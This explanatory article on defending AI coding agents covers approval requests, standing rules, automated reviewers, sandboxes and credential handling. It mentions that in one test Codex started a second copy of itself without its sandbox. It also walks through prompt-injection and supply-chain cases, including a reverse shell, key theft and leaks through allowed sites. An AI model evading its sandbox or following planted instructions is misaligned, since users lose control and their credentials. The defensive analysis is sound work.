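The gap between standing rules and approval of every action probably isn't due to how people joined the groups. Yan assigned the first participants at random and later recruited more people only for the standing-rules group, but the gap was slightly larger, at 25.0 points, among the first 94 participants in the analysis.

Overreach can also be harmless. A traveller may be glad to have the assistant phone to confirm a flight, and all 31 people whose rules sent them that request approved it. Excluding that call, people with standing rules still approved 61% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 32% for people who saw every action. Before the simulated day, participants had answered questions about similar actions. Those with standing rules later approved 24 of 56 requests for actions to which they had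 answered "never".

Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, with no reliable difference between the groups. People with standing rules therefore had no obvious sign that they were letting more through.

### From these tests to real work

Harmful requests were far more common in both studies than in ordinary use. They made up half of all requests in the study by Hossain and colleagues. In Yan's study, 7 of the 18 actions were overreach, as were 7 of the 10 requests that people with the automated reviewer had to answer. Someone who sees a bad request every minute or so has good reason to keep reading them, and neither study lasted long enough to show much habituation. In Anthropic's test, where each session contained one dangerous request, people stopped a much smaller share. That test differed in other ways too, so the rarity of dangerous requests may not explain the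 whole difference.

Whether stating the consequences is worthwhile also depends on how rare harmful requests are. Suppose a person receives 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful, and answers as the volunteers did. With short descriptions, the person would approve five or six harmful requests and refuse about 82 harmless ones. With stated consequences, the person would approve two or three harmful requests, refuse about 140 harmless ones, and spend almost five more hours deciding. That could be worthwhile for payments or for sending out confidential files. For routine commands, most people would probably stop reading long before the last request, and the advantage of the longer requests might disappear.

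Neither study tested shell commands or software installations. The results apply best to attacks that leave warning signs in the agent's history. In the Downloads folder case, a log could have shown that the instruction to install a package came from a file rather than the user. In the Mozilla demonstration, a log would have shown only that Claude Code was following the project's own setup notes, as the user had more or less asked it to do.

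Even a perfect history would have contained no warning about Microsoft's hijacked agent-framework package. A monitor that tracks the agent's files and tool calls cannot show the consequence of running a third-party program unless it also has information about what that program does.

Standing rules have a related problem, because the software has to know which actions a rule covers. Yan built a separate system that uses a language model to read each tool's name, description and expected inputs and sort the tool by consequence. When Yan simulated a ban on each kind of action, the ban failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have covered and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. The system also cannot distinguish safe from dangerous uses of the same tool. This is a serious limitation for coding agents, since a single shell tool can read a file, delete a folder, install a package or send data to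 a stranger.

### What products offer

Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposals published between 2024 and 2026 for letting users control an agent's permissions. They compared the proposals with five commercial products that they tried in May and June 2026: Claude's chatbot, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes.

The proposals generally have one or more of three aims. Twelve reduce the work of writing rules, for example by accepting plain language or predicting what the user wants. Eleven state the rules in a precise formal language, and twelve enforce them by a method that gives the same answer every time. No proposal fully achieves all three. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, while most of the products allow this at least in part.

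Three of the proposals track information much like the monitor in the invoice study. They label data as public or private and control which tools may receive it. None of the five products offered users such labels.

Four of the products let users choose from a fixed list of permissions. In Claude's chatbot, the choices for each tool are "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". Yan gave participants almost the same three choices, including a middle option that postpones the decision. The fifth product, ChatGPT's agent mode, worked in a remote browser and had no permission settings for that browser. It opened Gmail in the browser without approval, although ChatGPT needed permission to open Gmail in chat mode.

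Michael and Roesner conclude that commercial products tend to make users choose between frequent approval requests and an automated reviewer they can barely see or control. Codex was somewhat better, because its automated reviewer was off by default and had a visible switch. But the switch applied to every tool in the session, so users could not have the reviewer handle file edits while approving emails themselves.

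Coding tools also let users write rules about which commands an agent may run. According to Anthropic, in Claude Code, which was not among the five products, a ban overrides any other rule, and a rule requiring approval overrides one that allows the command. A user can allow a broad class of commands and still require approval for the riskiest ones. OpenAI describes similar rules for Codex, which match the opening words of a command. Because these rules match a command's wording, a user can allow or forbid a particular installer but can't write a rule that forbids every command that would send their files to a stranger.

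The content of the requests has changed less. Claude Code displays a short description and the exact command, much like the second version in the study by Hossain and colleagues. The code editor VS Code has gone further. Microsoft's *Visual Studio Code 1.120* (2026) introduced a risk assessment for terminal commands in May. According to GitHub (2026), this experimental feature adds an AI-generated risk level and a short explanation to the approval request.

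VS Code comes closer than the other products to stating a consequence, but its explanation is a model's judgement of the command, whereas the statements in the invoice study were based on a record of what the agent had done. The risk level also gives the user a verdict, which Hossain and colleagues deliberately left out. Their results therefore don't show whether VS Code's version helps, and it could hurt if people come to approve everything marked as low risk.

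VS Code also has a setting called Assisted permissions, in which a model approves some actions and passes the rest to the user, much as in Yan's second group. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* warns that the model can make mistakes and that the setting doesn't replace the user's judgement.

Salerno and colleagues recommend that requests also show whether and how an action can be undone, with stronger warnings for actions that can't be. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel. A countdown would suit an email draft or a change to a file under version control, but not the installation of an unknown package.

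Yan also suggests that software learn from repeated answers and propose a narrower rule, such as allowing messages to one particular recipient. Codex already does something similar when it asks for approval. It may propose a rule for commands that begin with the same words, and OpenAI tells users to check those words carefully before accepting. Users have to do this in the middle of a task, when people are least inclined to read.

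## Sandboxes, and credentials kept out of reach

Better confirmation requests and standing rules only help if a person or a program recognises a dangerous action before it runs. Sandboxing and keeping credentials out of reach assume that hostile code will sometimes run anyway, and limit what it can reach. With these limits, the stealer in Microsoft's hijacked package would have found no keys, or had no way to send them out, even if the package's genuine name had fooled everyone.

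The number of installations makes this attractive. In *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks*, Adebayo (2026) reports measurements by the security company Bloom Security, which found that AI agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and nearly 350 on a developer's, not counting the packages that these require. If each decision took 33 seconds, as the request with a stated consequence did for Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, 350 decisions would take more than three hours a month, and the developer still would not know what was inside the packages.

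### File limits, network limits and disposable machines

A file limit determines which folders a program can read or change, and a network limit determines which sites it can contact. The operating system enforces both while the program runs, however harmless the command looked beforehand. According to Anthropic, a command in Claude Code's sandbox has no direct route to the internet. Its traffic has to pass through a proxy, a relay outside the sandbox that checks each destination against a list. The script in the Mozilla demonstration got the command that opened the reverse shell by querying a public DNS server directly. Inside this sandbox, the query would have failed and the command would never have reached the machine.

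The network limit also depends on the file limit, because code that can change any file can tamper with other software on the machine to get its network access back.

A user can also give the agent a disposable machine that holds little besides the project. This may be a container (an isolated environment that shares the computer's operating system) or a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system). Deleting the machine also removes any SSH keys or background programs that an attacker planted there, but changes to a shared project folder remain. Anthropic considers a virtual machine the strongest separation. It also warns that Claude Code's built-in sandbox isn't enough for unattended work, because it covers only shell commands and the programs they start. Claude's file tools and any MCP servers on the user's computer run outside the sandbox.

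### What Claude Code and Codex restrict by default

Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user turns it on, and it doesn't run directly on Windows. Once it is on, commands can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. They can still read almost the whole computer, including files that hold credentials, because Anthropic supplies no built-in list of credentials to block. The list of allowed sites starts empty. If the sandbox can't start, for example because a component is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without it.

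The user can keep the ordinary approval requests or let most sandboxed commands run without them. Even then, Claude Code in Manual mode requests approval when a command needs a site that isn't on the list, and before it retries a failed command outside the sandbox. In Auto mode, the automated reviewer decides instead. An allow rule that matches the command also approves the retry, so a rule saved for convenience can let that command run outside the sandbox without an approval request. Users can prevent this by turning off such retries.

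Codex's sandbox is on by default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, commands can write only to the project folder and temporary folders, and they have no network access. Within the project, the git records and Codex's settings folder are read-only. Codex asks before it edits files elsewhere or runs a command that needs the network. OpenAI advises users who want to keep commands from reading secrets to write a rule that blocks this, which implies that commands can otherwise read them. An example in OpenAI's *Permissions* makes the project writable, hides the files where projects often store keys, and allows access to a short list of sites.

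Sandbox limits are reliable only if nobody, including the agent, can switch them off. In Forever Security's test, Codex started a second copy of itself without the sandbox. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a company policy that permits only sandboxed modes, which might have prevented this.

In October 2025, Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reported that sandboxing had reduced approval requests by 84% in the company's internal use. Anthropic doesn't explain how it measured this, and the figure doesn't measure how many attacks the sandbox stopped. But the remaining requests should be easier to judge because many of them name an unfamiliar site, which the requests in the Mozilla demonstration would not have done.

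Sandboxes can still fail to prevent harm. After a blocked DNS lookup, Claude might have proposed running the same setup command outside the sandbox, and a developer who wanted a working project might have agreed. The 2025 article also said that sandboxing would leave even a successful prompt injection "fully isolated". Anthropic's current documentation says more cautiously that a sandbox is not a complete boundary, which is more accurate because the tool lets commands read most credential files unless the user intervenes.

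### Credentials that are worth less to a thief

Trent recommends short-lived tokens that last for a single job, so that a thief can't use them afterwards. In the breach that began with the Nx plugin, a token with a one-hour life would have expired before UNC6426 started exploring the company's GitHub account. Short-lived tokens give less protection against a malicious program that is still running, because it can try to request new ones. The stealer in agent-framework tried to do this with Azure tokens, and an attacker with a reverse shell could do the same.

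A narrow scope limits what a token permits. If UNC6426's AWS credentials had only allowed it to deploy one application, the group could still have damaged that application but not taken over the whole account.

A third method is a broker, a program outside the sandbox that uses a key on the agent's behalf without revealing it. Claude Code's sandbox can do this by giving commands a meaningless placeholder instead of, say, a GitHub token. When a command sends a request to a site the user has approved for that token, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token. Malware that copied the placeholder would not get the token itself.

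Hostile code can still misuse a brokered key while it runs, because the broker also attaches the key to requests from that code, so the key's scope has to be narrow as well. For example, according to Anthropic, the GitHub broker in Claude Code's cloud sessions checks that the agent uploads code only to the branch chosen for the task. The placeholder method takes more work on the user's own computer, where the proxy has to decrypt the traffic, which requires an experimental setting. On Macs, a command can't read a protected credential file at all, so tools that log in with that file stop working.

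In Codex's cloud version, setup scripts install the project's packages with full internet access and any secrets the user has configured. Codex then removes the secrets before the agent starts and, by default, runs the agent offline, according to OpenAI's *Agent internet access* and its security documentation. This protects the secrets from an agent that later reads planted instructions, but a malicious package can still steal them during installation, when both the secrets and the network are available. Users can limit this risk by configuring only the secrets that the installation needs.

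Publishers are also replacing stored keys with trusted publishing, in which a package registry accepts a short-lived proof of identity from a project's build system. The project then has no permanent publishing token that could be stolen. This method depends on the registry identifying the right project. Adebayo reports that npm recognised trusted GitHub repositories by name instead of by permanent number, so attackers could have published malicious releases of more than 1,500 packages without stealing a credential. GitHub released a fix on 2 October 2026, almost four months after Bloom Security reported the flaw.

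### Install scripts and waiting periods

npm's decision in July 2026 to block dependencies' install scripts by default followed pnpm, a rival installer for JavaScript packages, which had done the same in January 2025, according to Robert. OpenSourceMalware objects that npm's approval step hands the decision back to the same person with the same deadline, and expects people to treat the approvals as they treat browser permission dialogs. It adds that attackers kept using VS Code's automatic tasks after Microsoft switched them off by default in January 2026.

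The objection is fair when the developer has to assess a package's script. But most of the protection comes from blocking the scripts of packages that nobody approves, which no longer run. Attackers still use VS Code tasks, but that doesn't show that the tasks succeed as often as before.

A waiting period makes an installer ignore a release until it has been public for a set time. Support for it spread quickly in 2025 and 2026, but the defaults differ widely.

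| Tool | Default wait for a new release |
|---|---|
| npm | none, though the user can set one |
| pnpm 11 | one day |
| pip | none, though the user can set one |
| Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates | three days, except for security fixes |
| VS Code extensions | two hours for automatic updates, none for certain trusted publishers |

pnpm's *Mitigating supply chain attacks* justifies the one-day wait by pointing out that defenders usually detect malware quickly. *pip v26.1 adds support for “Relative Dependency Cooldowns”* likewise reports that most malicious packages on PyPI disappear within hours. *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) cites William Woodruff's review of ten attacks, in eight of which the malicious release was a threat for less than a week. Ten cases are few, but they suggest that a seven-day wait would stop most attacks of this kind.

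VS Code's two-hour delay on automatic extension updates looks too short. The tampered Claude Code extension was in Cursor's marketplace for about 11 hours, so a two-hour delay there would still have left users exposed for about nine. VS Code's delay also doesn't apply when a user installs an extension for the first time or updates it by hand.

Waiting periods can interrupt ordinary work. Classmethod's *pnpm v11 minimumReleaseAge Causes Dependabot CI Failures* describes automated builds that failed because pnpm blocked a package less than a day old. The project used that package only because another package required it, and that package's maintainers publish a new version almost every day. A team in this position can exempt the package or shorten the wait, but either change removes some protection.

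### One program in four settings

The table covers a case in which a malicious program is hidden in a project's test files, and an agent runs the tests before anyone notices. The developer's laptop holds an SSH key, an AWS key and a GitHub token. The program searches environment variables and the usual folders for keys, uploads what it finds to the attacker's server, and tries to open a reverse shell. The results in the table follow from how the limits work, not from an experiment, and they assume that no allowed site will pass data on to the attacker.

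| Limits | Keys | Reverse shell | What the attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | attacker gets all three | opens with the developer's full access | read or change any of the developer's files and arrange to return |
| Files only | attacker gets all three, unless the limits also prevent reading them | opens inside the sandbox | copy readable files and change the project |
| Network only | program finds all three but can't send them | fails | leave changes on the laptop that take effect later |
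| Both, with no keys present | program finds nothing | fails | change the project |

If the sandbox limits only file access, the damage depends on whether it restricts reading as well as writing. Claude Code's defaults restrict writing, so the program could still copy all three keys and send them to the attacker. If the developer had also blocked the folders that hold keys and removed the token from the environment variables, the attacker would still get the project's code and any other readable files. The reverse shell opens in both cases, but the sandbox restricts every command the attacker types into it, so the attacker could not, for instance, add an SSH key to the developer's home folder.

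If the sandbox limits only network access, the upload and the reverse shell both fail, but the program could still change files anywhere in the developer's account. It could leave behind code that later runs outside the sandbox and sends the keys. The laptop therefore needs the same careful clean-up as if the theft had succeeded, though the developer may think the danger has passed.

With both limits and no keys, neither part of the attack works. The network limit alone would have blocked the upload, but removing the keys protects the developer if they approve a connection by mistake. If Claude Code asked whether the tests could contact the attacker's server and the developer clicked yes out of habit, the attacker would get any keys within reach. Without keys, the same click would still give the attacker a shell inside the sandbox and a copy of the project.

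### Costs and gaps

Anthropic describes sandboxing as "safe but high-maintenance", because users have to configure each new capability. Docker, which many projects use to run databases and other services, doesn't work in Claude Code's sandbox. Most database drivers can't connect from inside it, even to a site the user has allowed, and on Macs git can't upload or download code over SSH. The usual remedy is to exempt the command, which then runs with the developer's full access. A developer under pressure may keep adding exemptions, much as many users have added broad allow rules.

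Many tasks need network access, and data could leak through any allowed site. The proxy in Claude Code's sandbox normally checks only the site's name, not the contents of encrypted traffic. Anthropic warns that allowing a site as broad as GitHub can let data leak, since anyone can open an account there and receive uploads. A network limit that allowed GitHub would not have stopped Quietvault's upload.

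Users who switch on internet access in Codex's cloud version can use a ready-made list of sites for downloading packages, which includes GitHub and other large services that host content for the public. PromptArmor's *Configuring Codex securely across every platform and use case* says that researchers have demonstrated leaks through sites on this list and that the attacks still work. PromptArmor sells security services, but the risk is plain from the list itself. OpenAI lets users restrict the agent to requests that fetch data, which blocks ordinary uploads, but information can still leak through the address in a request.

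A sandbox doesn't check the work that comes out of it. The agent must be able to change the project, so hostile code running in the sandbox can change it too. If the developer accepts the altered code, it may later run on a company server that holds the keys the sandbox kept away. A malicious package that the agent adds to the project's requirements can also get out this way, because the company's build server will install it with access to deployment credentials. Claude Code's sandbox stops commands from changing some risky files in the project, such as the agent's own settings and VS Code's configuration folder, but it has to leave ordinary source code writable.

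### Decisions that still need a person

Someone has to decide which sites a task needs, which credentials to supply and how much each should permit. The user or the company can do this before the agent starts, without having to judge a command. Claude Code has a stricter setting that makes the sandbox refuse every site that isn't on the list of allowed sites, instead of asking the user.

A person also has to review the finished changes. OpenAI advises users to read Codex's diffs as they would any other proposed change, and Anthropic recommends checking the writable folders after an unattended session. New packages and files that run automatically need particular attention, because a single line there can bring in a lot of outside code.

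Exemptions, deployments, irreversible deletions and publishing need a decision too, since the damage can extend beyond the sandbox. Since May 2026, npm has let maintainers hold a new release until one of them approves it with a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. GitHub introduced this so that credentials stolen from a build system would not be enough to spread malware. The hold is optional, but GitHub said in July that it expects to block direct publishing by tokens that skip the second proof from around January 2027. A maintainer who receives an approval request knows whether the team has just made a release, an advantage that the developers installing agent-framework lacked.
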